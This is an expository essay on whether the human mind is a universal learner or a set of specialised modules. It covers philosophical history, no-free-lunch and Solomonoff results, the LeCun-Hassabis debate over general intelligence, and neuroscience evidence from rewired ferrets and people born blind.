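# How General the Human Mind Is, and What That Says About Designed Minds

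## What it means to call a mind a universal learner

A child born anywhere can grow up speaking any human language and, with training, can enter nearly any human trade, but no one can look once at a million random digits and then recite them. Both facts concern the range of the human mind, meaning the set of things it can come to do, know or understand. Some researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science regard the brain as close to a universal learner that gets its content from experience and culture. Others regard it as a specialised organ, like the eye or the liver, whose range natural selection set by adapting it to the problems our ancestors faced. The disagreement is centuries old, but it has recently become practical because engineers now build systems that learn and want to know what they can infer from the human mind about other kinds of minds.

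Part of the quarrel comes from the word "universal", which writers attach to at least four different claims:

1. A mind can run any procedure.
2. A mind can learn any pattern.
3. Any normal child can acquire the skills of any culture.
4. Human beings can understand anything that is understandable at all.

### How the four claims come apart

The claim about procedures, the least controversial of the four, is that a mind can carry out any step-by-step procedure given unlimited time and memory. This ability is called universal computation. A person with a pencil, endless paper and a list of instructions can work through any program that a computer can run, although one second of a modern processor's work would take her several lifetimes. Without the paper she would soon fail, because people can't hold many intermediate results in their heads.

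A universal learner is a system that could acquire any learnable skill or pattern from suitable experience. The phrase means little until one specifies how much time, memory and data the learner gets. A list of a million random decimal digits shows why. Each digit carries log₂10, or about 3.32, bits of information, so the list carries about 3.3 million bits, or 415 kilobytes. Because the digits are random, they almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself, so a learner has to store them rather than find a rule that generates them. A cheap memory card has room for the whole list many times over. A person retains almost none of it after one glance, but could copy all of it into a notebook in a couple of months. The person is limited by speed and storage, so the failure to learn the list at a glance counts only against the claim that humans are universal learners with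 no limits on either.

The claim about children compares human beings with one another by the skills that people in some culture have already learned. The claim about understanding has no such standard for comparison. The physicist David Deutsch, who defends it, calls a being with this capacity for understanding a universal explainer.

Each of these can be true while another is false. A new computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing until somebody installs a program that learns, so universal computation does not make a machine a universal learner. Universal computation does not guarantee understanding either. The woman with the pencil may execute every line of a program that checks a mathematical proof without knowing what the theorem means.

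Suppose that any normal puppy could learn whatever any dog has ever learned. The claim about children would then be true of dogs too, but still no puppy would learn English. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby point out that a toddler learns English and the family dog does not, and they attribute the difference to mechanisms that human brains have and canine brains lack. They add that humans cannot learn to echolocate as well as bats, though our brains are far larger. (A bat's ears and voice must help too, so brains don't account for the whole difference.) Even if all members of a species can learn the same things, those things may be few. The claim that anyone can be anything is therefore as consistent with a specialised brain as with a general one, as long as everybody has the same kind of brain.

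Conversely, a species could contain universal explainers even if the claim about children were false of it. Imagine a species born into castes, in which some members could never master physics but the ablest could in time understand anything. Understanding also differs from skill. A zoologist may know exactly how a bat finds a moth in the dark and be unable to do it, and people caught balls long before anyone wrote down the laws of motion.

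A partial exception is a learner with no limits on its time, memory or data, which could presumably learn to follow any procedure and so would also be capable of universal computation. But any real brain has limits, and with limits, universal learning no longer implies universal computation. For example, an enormous table that stored the right answer to every question up to a certain length could reproduce any pattern of that size, given enough examples, but it could not carry out an open-ended calculation.

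General intelligence is a weaker notion than any kind of universality. It means competence, or the ability to gain it, across a wide range of tasks. A mind could have a great deal of general intelligence and still never learn whole classes of pattern. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have argued in public over this difference between generality and universality.

### What a learner needs before it can learn

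A trait is innate if it develops reliably without the individual learning it from the experience in question. An innate trait need not be present at birth. Infants are born without teeth, as Cosmides and Tooby remark, but nobody concludes that children learn to have them. A child needs food to grow teeth but does not learn to grow them from the food. An innate trait need not be fixed either. The blue-headed wrasse is a fish that lives in groups of one male and many females, and when the male dies, the largest female turns into a male. The change depends on a social event, but the disposition to undergo it is innate.

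Plasticity is the capacity of a nervous system to change its structure or function with experience. It is weaker evidence of universality than people often assume, because a system may respond strongly along a few built-in dimensions and hardly at all along the rest. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of the arrowleaf plant. A seed grows wide leaves in water and a genetically identical seed grows narrow ones on dry land, but reading poetry to the plant has no effect on its leaves. The same logic applies to brains. To learn how plastic a brain is, one has to ask which changes in experience affect it, and how.

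Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data. Take the sequence 2, 4, 8. Most people expect 16 next, following the rule 2ⁿ. The rule n² − n + 2 also yields 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2 and 3, but when n is 4 it yields 14. Nothing in the three numbers favours one rule over the other, so the preference has to come from the learner. Children are in the same position when an adult points at a rabbit and says "rabbit", since the word might refer to the ears, the fur or the animal. Toddlers assume that a new word names the whole object, according to research that Cosmides and Tooby cite. Such a bias may be innate, or earlier learning may have put it there. (The taste for doubling surely owes something to school.)

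An evolved module is a mental mechanism that natural selection shaped for one kind of problem, such as choosing food or recognising faces. Cosmides and Tooby believe the mind consists largely of modules. Whether they are right is a separate question from whether anything in the mind is innate, because a single all-purpose learning procedure, if the brain has one, is just as innate as modules would be.

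"Nature or nurture?" looks like a poor question. Cosmides and Tooby liken it to asking whether the length or the width of a rectangle matters more to its area. It does make sense to ask what explains the differences in area between rectangles. If they all have the same width, every difference comes from length, and the reverse is true if they all have the same length. Geneticists ask a similar question when they estimate how much of the variation in a trait, within one population and one environment, is associated with variation in genes. The estimate can change when the environment does, and it describes the population rather than any individual. Genes could account for 80 per cent of the variance in height across a forest of oaks without accounting for four fifths of any one oak's height.

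Learning makes the opposition even harder to maintain, because learning requires something that learns. Cosmides and Tooby observe that three-pound brains learn and three-pound bowls of oatmeal do not, and they conclude that the mechanism that causes learning must itself be unlearned. This goes slightly too far, because people also learn new ways of learning. A child who has learned to read, for example, can then learn from books. But the argument does establish that the chain must begin with some mechanism that nobody learned. There is a real dispute about whether that mechanism is small and general or large and full of specific expectations about faces, objects and words, and evidence can bear on it.

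### Blank paper, veined marble and a dozen infants

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke supposed the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters", and argued that its contents come from experience. He divided experience into sensation and reflection. Through sensation, the mind gets ideas such as yellow, cold and bitter from outer objects. Through reflection, it notices its own operations, such as doubting and reasoning, and forms ideas of them.

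Locke gave the mind more built-in structure than popular retellings of his blank slate suggest. He thought it had powers of its own, including the ability to compound and abstract ideas. His infant starts with these powers but no content, which is close to what researchers now call learning from scratch, where a learner starts with no useful content and acquires it during life through a built-in learning procedure. Locke also thought such a mind had limits. However lofty its speculations, he wrote, it "stirs not one jot beyond" the ideas that sense or reflection has offered it, so in that respect he did not believe in universal explainers.

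The German philosopher Leibniz thought that experience alone could not account for all our knowledge. His chief argument, in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a commentary on Locke (modernised English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2005), concerned necessary truths. The senses give us only instances, and no number of instances proves that something must always be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to assume the same of the far north. Yet the truths of arithmetic hold without exception, and we can prove that they do. Leibniz inferred that the proof must rest on principles within us, which the senses prompt us to notice.

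Leibniz thought that ideas are innate in us as tendencies and dispositions, not that babies contemplate arithmetic. He compared two blocks of marble. One is uniform and could be carved into Hercules as easily as any other shape. The other has veins that mark out Hercules, so the figure is in a way already in the stone, though a sculptor must do much work to reveal it. In present-day terms, the veins are an inductive bias. Someone who rejects the argument from necessity (perhaps we learn the rules of arithmetic and then work out what follows from them) can still find the marble a good picture of how a learner might lean towards some conclusions before seeing the evidence.

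Leibniz suspected that he and Locke were closer than they seemed. Locke had accepted reflection as a source of ideas, and to reflect is to attend to what is already within us. Leibniz also noted that no page or surface is perfectly uniform. If he was right, every learner starts with some built-in structure, and the two men differed over how much there is and how much it settles in advance.

Two centuries later the American psychologist John B. Watson gave the claim about children its best-known form. Watson founded behaviourism, a programme for studying observable behaviour instead of consciousness. In a passage from his 1925 book *Behaviorism*, quoted in Times Higher Education, he asked for a dozen infants and "my own specified world to bring them up in". He guaranteed that he could take any one of them at random and turn it into a doctor, a lawyer, an artist, a beggar or a thief, whatever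 its talents and ancestry. People who repeat the boast often leave out the next sentence, in which Watson admits that he is going beyond his facts.

Watson was going far beyond his facts. His most famous experiment used one infant, "Little Albert", whom he and Rosalie Rayner made afraid of a white rat by striking a steel bar behind the boy's head when he reached for the animal. Moore, in *Watson's Classical Behaviorism* (2017), regards this as a proof of concept more than a formally designed experiment, and notes that two later investigators had less success in similar work with children. Moore also makes it plain that Watson's infants were not blank, since Watson held that they were born with three emotional responses: fear at loud sounds or loss of support, rage at restraint, and love at stroking. Conditioning then widened the range of things that triggered these responses. Every career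 on Watson's list was one that humans had already mastered, so even complete success with all twelve children would have left open whether people can learn things that no human has ever learned.

The linguist Noam Chomsky brought innate structure back to the centre of the subject. In 1959 he published a hostile review of *Verbal Behavior*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain language by conditioning. Chomsky argued that children acquire a grammar much richer than an unprepared learner could get from the speech around them, and he later proposed that all human beings share an innate faculty for language. If he is right, a child's ability to learn any human language is poor evidence that the human mind is a general learner. All human languages may suit the same specialised learner, and every child might fail to learn an invented language built on quite different principles.

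### Three inferences to designed minds

The conclusions people draw about designed minds from each side of this debate depend on different senses of "universal". Both sides can agree about the million digits, which any phone can store. Whether human ability lies near a ceiling depends mostly on the claim about understanding. If humans are universal explainers, a designed mind could think faster than we do and remember far more, but we could in principle understand any idea it had. If natural selection set our range, there is no particular reason to think that range is the widest possible.

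Whether other minds would resemble ours depends on how much a learner gets from the world and how much is built in. Two general learners in the same world, each with few built-in expectations, might well arrive at similar concepts whatever they were made of. But if much of what is recognisably human, such as jealousy or disgust, comes from modules that evolved for hunter-gatherer life, a designer who left those modules out could produce a mind that was competent and very unlike ours.

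The remaining inference is that a machine raised like a human child would acquire a human-like mind. Watson's guarantee doesn't support this, because he asked for healthy human infants and specified only the world around them. Dogs have lived in human households for thousands of years without acquiring human-like minds. How much a designed learner would need besides the upbringing depends on how much of the machinery that children bring to theirs is unique to humans.

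## What mathematics says about learning everything

The claim that a mind can run any procedure has had a precise meaning since 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on an endless paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square and looks up a line in a finite table of rules. That line gives the symbol to write there, the direction to move by one square, and the part of the table to use next. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other by reading a description of it from the tape and working through its steps one at a time. Anything that can do the same, given enough memory, is called Turing complete.

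A person with unlimited paper is Turing complete because she can read a symbol, look up a rule, write a symbol and move to the next square, which is all a Turing machine does. Without the paper, her memory is finite, like a laptop's. People who call a brain or a laptop Turing complete mean that it would be if it had unlimited memory.

Even very simple systems can be Turing complete. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. It is Turing complete but not intelligent. A Turing-complete mind could follow any procedure somebody gave it, but it might be very bad at finding one for itself.

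The same gap weakens one argument about machines. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, so it can presumably simulate a brain. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the inference from this to artificial general intelligence, arguing that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems concerned. Even if that objection fails, the principle may not help much, because the existence of a program equivalent to a human brain would not give anyone a way to find it.

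### No free lunch

Learners have to find rules from examples, and about this the mathematics is less encouraging. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no to strings of three binary digits. There are 2³ = 8 strings. A function, in the mathematician's sense, assigns an answer to every string, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. Now show the learner the right answers for seven of the eight strings. Two of the 256 functions still fit, and they disagree about the eighth string. Here is one such pair:

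| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More 1s than 0s" | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Exactly two 1s" | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

A learner who has seen every string except 111 has no evidence favoring either rule. The same is true with fewer examples. After five strings, eight functions still fit, and for each of the three unseen strings, four of the functions give yes and four give no.

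*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions, or 1/k of them, produce any given answer. So if all functions are equally likely, no learner beats chance on inputs it has not seen. Someone who always expects a pattern to break will do just as well on average as someone who expects it to continue. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, and the computer scientist David Wolpert published a famous version in 1996.

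A learner that uses experience to find out which expectations work is still learning from examples, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies. The learner can infer nothing about the next problem from past ones unless it already assumes that problems resemble each other.

The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with an inborn rule that maps each of nineteen numbers to one of the same nineteen. Every day a number comes up, and only creatures whose rule returns that number survive. After three different numbers have come up, every survivor's rule is right for those three. But if the population began with every possible rule in equal proportions, only one survivor in nineteen gets through a fourth day with a new number, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection.

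The theorem settles one point in the dispute between Locke and Leibniz. A mind with no innate structure, like a block of marble without veins, could store the cases it had met but could not generalise from them. How much innate structure a learner needs remains open. A mild preference for short rules might be enough, or it might take a thousand evolved modules.

### Why learning works anyway

The theorem depends on treating all functions as equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this assumption is far from true of the world. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A random string, such as the list of a million digits, has high complexity. Most strings are like the random one, and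 fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program at least eleven bits shorter than the string itself. Data drawn evenly from all the possibilities would therefore almost always contain nothing to learn.

Real data look quite different. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as online clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained convolutional networks, neural networks designed for images, to classify the rows. The design of these networks assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, which makes no sense for a table. The networks still did well on rows they had not seen. Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of this success to a general tendency towards simplicity that the networks and the data share.

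They also tested GPT-2, an early language model, before any training, when its connections were still set at random. It was far more likely to produce simple sequences, such as 0 repeated ten times, than complex ones, so some preference for simplicity evidently comes with the design. If most real problems have simple structure, a learner that favours such structure can handle a very wide range of them, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out.

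Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this but ask what simplicity is relative to, since the length of a description depends on the language. In English, "more 1s than 0s" and "exactly two 1s" are about equally short, but one could invent a language with a single word for either. Any preference can therefore be described as a preference for short descriptions in some language. Defending simplicity on the grounds that it has worked well so far assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what is in doubt.

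Ebtekar and colleagues start from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Programs that predict the data badly count for less as more data come in. No computer can carry out the method, because no procedure can tell in general which programs will run forever without producing anything. Ebtekar and colleagues give the ideal learner access to all the information a real learner has, and measure the length of programs relative to that information. They prove that a rival can then predict substantially better only if its program already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. The learner may still predict badly, but no realistic alternative would do much better. The result assumes unlimited time and memory, so it describes an upper limit that no brain could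 reach.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialised and that our feeling of generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and that such an architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

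Taken literally, this last claim is false. For any computable learner that guesses each digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the earlier digits, there is a computable sequence on which every guess is wrong, however long the learner runs and however much memory it has. A machine can produce this sequence by running the learner and writing down the opposite of each guess. A larger learner might predict this sequence correctly, but the same method would produce another sequence that it always gets wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, and Ebtekar and colleagues use it to explain why no computable predictor can match all the others.

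Hassabis could still defend a weaker but important claim. A Turing-complete learner can follow the rule behind a sequence if somebody tells it the rule. So a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computable task after suitable instruction, though she could not discover every computable pattern by watching.

LeCun supports his side by counting the possible visual tasks. He gave an early version of the argument in an interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose that each is either active or inactive, and that a visual task means answering yes or no to each pattern of activity. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. Each pattern can have either answer, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. (In the interview LeCun gave the number of tasks as 2^1,000,000, which is only the number of patterns.) In the fuller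 version he compares this number with the brain's capacity. If a brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each takes 32 bits to describe, then describing them all takes 3.2×10^15 bits. Such a brain can compute at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different functions, a negligible fraction of the possible tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical mind. The brain has enough possible settings to cover every task only if there are 51 fibres or fewer, because 2^51 is less than 3.2×10^15 and 2^52 is more. A machine with a thousand times the brain's storage could handle up to 61 fibres. A computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10^80) could handle up to 265. All these limits are far below a million. LeCun may well accept this result, since he objects to calling any intelligence general. But the count gives no reason to think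 that humans are narrower than machines.

It is also not clear that a mind that cannot perform these tasks is missing anything. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) programs of b bits or less, so fewer than 2^(b+1) functions can be described in b bits. Even if b were 10^80, these would be a negligible share of LeCun's functions. Nearly all the others are patternless lists of answers that one could only memorise, like the million random digits but vastly longer.

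LeCun offers a kind of answer by comparing what we cannot perceive to the heat in a gas. We know the gas's pressure and temperature but almost nothing about its individual molecules, whose motion may have a strong structure that we are "not wired to perceive". He may be right that we miss such patterns, but the total number of functions is no evidence for it, because almost all of those functions have no pattern.

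LeCun makes a better argument in the same interview. If a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order, no information would be lost, and a description of the new order would fit into about 2.3 megabytes. A learner with no expectations about which fibres belong together would learn from the scrambled signals just as easily as from normal ones. LeCun is confident that the child would never see as well as other people, because connections in the visual cortex are mostly local and rely on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. If he is right, the brain is specialised in a sense that matters, since it would fail at a task with plenty of structure. But its bias suits almost all of the physical world, where nearby points tend to belong to the same object.

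### Scoring a mind by its range

Even if no learner can master everything, one can ask how wide a learner's range is. To measure this, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then builds a formula from that definition.

An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment is anything that takes in those actions and sends back further observations and rewards. It might be a game of chess, a maze or a market. Legg and Hutter admit every environment whose behaviour, including its probabilities, a computer could calculate, provided that the rewards never add up to more than 1. They write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all count equally, so each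 gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The universal intelligence of the agent is the sum over the whole set E of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), for all μ in E

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20. This weighting favors agents that try simple explanations first.

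The measure replaces a yes-or-no question about universality with a score. AIXI, Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction from prediction to action, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Humans presumably have a score too, but nobody can calculate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. The first is that an environment's complexity depends on which universal machine runs the programs. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so switching can still change the weights a great deal. The second is that almost all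 environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost completely on those at or below 100, so an agent could be helpless in nearly every environment and still score well.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some scope of tasks, taking account of the learner's priors (what it had built in), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from those it has practised. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce a skilled player without much intelligence. If two chess players are equally strong, but one has played fifty games and the other fifty million, the player with fifty games is more intelligent on Chollet's definition, provided it didn't start with a library of openings.

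Chollet's definition also fits the no-free-lunch theorem. Efficiency is relative to a set of tasks, so anyone who uses the definition has to say which tasks. Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

LeCun returned to the argument in February 2026 with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They contend that people call human intelligence general only because they define generality by what humans can do. They want AI researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task that humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

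Part of Goldfeder and colleagues' case rests on limited resources. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by focusing on one problem, and they doubt that a system that also folded laundry would predict those shapes as well.

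The point about energy depends on tasks having little in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that when tasks share structure, effort spent on one also helps with others. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem as an argument against general systems. Goldblum and colleagues reject this use of the theorem because real problems are not a random draw from all possible ones. The theorem does rule out a system that learns everything, but hardly anyone is trying to build one.

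Goldfeder and colleagues' new goal departs less from generality than it seems to, because a system that could learn to outdo humans at every human task would be general by most people's standards. Their definition doesn't settle which tasks outside the human domain are useful, a question they say they leave to others. A system may also learn a new task quickly because its builders gave it most of the answer, rather than because it learns well. Chollet's definition corrects for this difference, but theirs, as stated, does not.

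There seems to be no full published rebuttal yet. A Forbes article, reprinted by Machine Learning Times, welcomed the proposal as a much-needed change of direction. Other papers reach similar ideas by different routes. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also puts generality second to adaptivity, meaning a system's capacity to reconfigure itself for a new problem without human help, but it treats adaptivity as a stage on the way to general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* denies that general intelligence is a single thing, and predicts that AI systems will continue to combine superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others.

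In their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. LeCun had already said on the podcast, "Chess. We suck," and explained that we lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

This is a fair point about level of performance, since the best human performance at a task may be far below what is possible. But losing to a specialist is weak evidence about the breadth of a mind's abilities. Legg and Hutter give the example of Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997. They write that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

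Hassabis replied that it is amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people made the game for people to play, and one too hard for humans to follow would never have caught on. Aircraft are a better example, because nobody could adjust the laws of aerodynamics to suit us. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that humans adapt superbly, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Designing jet engines played no part in our evolution, so to keep their claim they would have to define that range broadly enough to include engineering. It would then also include building the machines that beat Carlsen.

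## How much of the brain is built for general learning

How much innate structure the human brain has is a question for biology, and researchers have answered it in very different ways.

### Many evolved modules

Cosmides and Tooby hold that the mind consists largely of evolved modules, a view called massive modularity. They think there are thousands of modules, each suited to a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced repeatedly.

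They argue partly from engineering. The same machine rarely solves two different problems well, which is why carpenters own both saws and screwdrivers and bodies have both hearts and livers. They suggest that a woman who chose a husband with the circuits she uses to choose food might prefer a huge bar of chocolate. The analogy is less decisive than it looks, because bodies also have hands, which can do many things our ancestors never did with them.

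They also argue that a specialised mechanism can have information about its subject built in. Light at sunset has a different mixture of wavelengths from light at noon, but grass looks green to us at both times because our colour vision has a built-in correction for the way sunlight changes. The same information can't be used for every subject, because what helps with one may mislead in another. Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, for example, works for people but not for stones. A method such as Bayes' rule for updating probabilities can apply to every subject only because it contains no information about any of them.

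Cosmides and Tooby adopt the American psychologist William James's idea that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. They treat abilities that our ancestors never needed as by-products. For example, we can skateboard because we evolved to balance on two legs. But if circuits that evolved for other purposes can combine to produce higher mathematics, we could not work out the limits of human ability even from a complete list of the circuits.

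In *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a looser version. He defines a module as a part of the mind that has its own function and can work or fail separately, like the tape deck in a hi-fi. Most modules are learning systems. A desert ant learns the distance and direction of its food, and a child's language module learns whatever language people speak around her. Two modules may even use the same learning procedure. They are still separate because natural selection designed each one to take in a particular kind of data and produce a particular kind of result.

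Carruthers cites experiments on navigation. Experimenters show a rat food in one corner of a rectangular box, disorient the rat and put it back. It then searches that corner and the diagonally opposite one equally often, because the two have the same geometry (for example, a long wall on the left and a short one on the right). It ignores strong scents and wall patterns that would tell the corners apart, although it can use such cues at other times. Children under six or seven make the same mistake in a room with one brightly coloured wall. So do adults if they have to repeat speech at the same time, but not if they have to repeat a complicated rhythm. Carruthers infers that a geometry module works alone in rats and young children, and that language later lets people combine its results with other information.

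His most ambitious argument is that a process that had to use everything a person believes would have too many combinations to compute, so the mind must consist wholly or largely of systems that each use only a little information. He wrote this in the early 2000s, when he could fairly say that large neural networks had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns. Today's language models are networks of roughly the kind he was describing, and they can apply information from almost any subject to almost any other. They may well develop specialised parts during training, but nobody has to build those parts in beforehand.

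### One learning procedure for everything

The opposite idea, the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, is based on the anatomy of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that does most of the processing for vision, language and planning. Its areas do very different jobs but have much the same layers and kinds of cell. In 1978 the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that they all repeat one basic circuit, and that an area's connections determine whether it processes sight or sound.

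In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes on neuroscience and AI, proposed that the whole brain is a universal learning machine. In his theory, it starts life with a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough initial architecture and a small set of simple circuits, such as those that make sugar pleasant to a newborn. It learns everything else. At birth, such a machine would contain a short program for learning and a vast memory filled with noise.

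In this theory, the cortex is a set of general-purpose units, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, switch the connections between those units on and off. A hundred units have about 10,000 possible one-way connections. By switching some on and others off, the brain could assemble a temporary program for counting the birds on a wire or comparing two tunes. Cannell called this model greatly oversimplified.

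Cannell's hypothesis is that one general procedure accounts for nearly everything the brain learns. His word "universal" can't mean that the brain could learn every computable pattern, since no computable learner can. He once put the share of information in the adult mind that comes from culture at 99.999 per cent, but this figure expresses his conviction and isn't a measurement. The theory is hard to refute by pointing to things people fail to learn, because its defenders can blame a lack of time or memory.

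### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The best test of cortical uniformity is to send an area a kind of input it doesn't normally receive. Many neuroscientists had assumed that each sensory area produces its own kind of sensation, whatever activates it. For example, pressing on a closed eyelid makes a person see flashes, as the neuroscientist Sarah Pallas's page at Georgia State University notes. If the assumption is right, signals from the eye that reach auditory cortex should seem like sounds.

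Pallas, Mriganka Sur and others tried this with ferrets, which are born at a very early stage of brain development. On the first day of life, surgeons destroyed tissue that retinal fibres would normally grow into, and cut the fibres that bring sound to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Retinal fibres then grew into the vacant relay, which passed their signals on to auditory cortex. (Earlier work on hamsters, which the review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes, had sent retinal fibres into the relay for touch as well.)

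Auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequencies, from low to high. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that in the rewired animals it contained a two-dimensional map of the retina. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, then looked for a more specific feature of visual cortex, cells that respond best to lines at a particular angle. Cells in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets were as selective for angle as cells in the visual cortex of three normal ones.

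The cells that respond best to particular angles were arranged less regularly in rewired auditory cortex than in normal visual cortex, where they sit around central points like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues counted about 4.5 of these points per square millimetre in normal visual cortex and 1.1 in rewired auditory cortex. They also injected a tracer to see which cells were connected. It marked an average of 12 patches of cells in visual cortex, 12 in rewired auditory cortex and 4 in normal auditory cortex, though the rewired patches were larger and less regular than the visual ones. The input had evidently reshaped the local wiring, but the tissue did not become a perfect copy of visual cortex. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the tissue itself and how much from the surgery.

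To find out whether ferrets could use this cortex, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rewired only one side of the brain. They trained each ferret to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light that the normal side of its brain could see. Then they showed it a light that only the rewired side could see. If the ferret took this for a sound, it would go to the sound side, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. The ferret went to the light side, which shows that it classed the signal with lights but doesn't prove that it had an experience of seeing.

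The researchers then destroyed parts of the brain to see which ones the animals needed. The ferrets still detected the light after losing the normal visual relay on the rewired side, but mostly failed after losing the rewired auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept this as powerful evidence that the rewired area drives visual behaviour, but deny that it took on a new function. They say a reorganised area must receive a new input, perform a computation that it does not perform in normal animals, and thereby contribute to behaviour. The ferrets had cells tuned to angles, but the behavioural test only required them to detect a light. Auditory cortex already detects signals, so it may have performed its normal computation on visual input.

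Von Melchner and her colleagues tested slightly more than that. They also found that ferrets using the rewired pathway could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though they couldn't see stripes as fine as ferrets with normal vision can. Still, Makin and Krakauer are right that nobody showed the ferrets using their new sensitivity to angles.

Their explanation fits Mountcastle's hypothesis fairly well. They quote the original researchers' suggestion that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". If so, the ferret experiment is evidence against the idea that auditory cortex contains elaborate machinery useful only for sound. It does not establish that a patch of cortex can take on every function.

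### Visual cortex in people born blind

The nearest thing to a rewiring experiment in humans is blindness from birth, which deprives the visual cortex of its usual input. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that the primary visual cortex became active when blind people read Braille. That activity might have been a side effect, so in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses while people read by touch. The pulses caused more mistakes in people blind from an early age, but not in sighted people doing a touch task. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two blind men who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. The men's visual cortex was more active when they heard recordings with the echoes than recordings without them.

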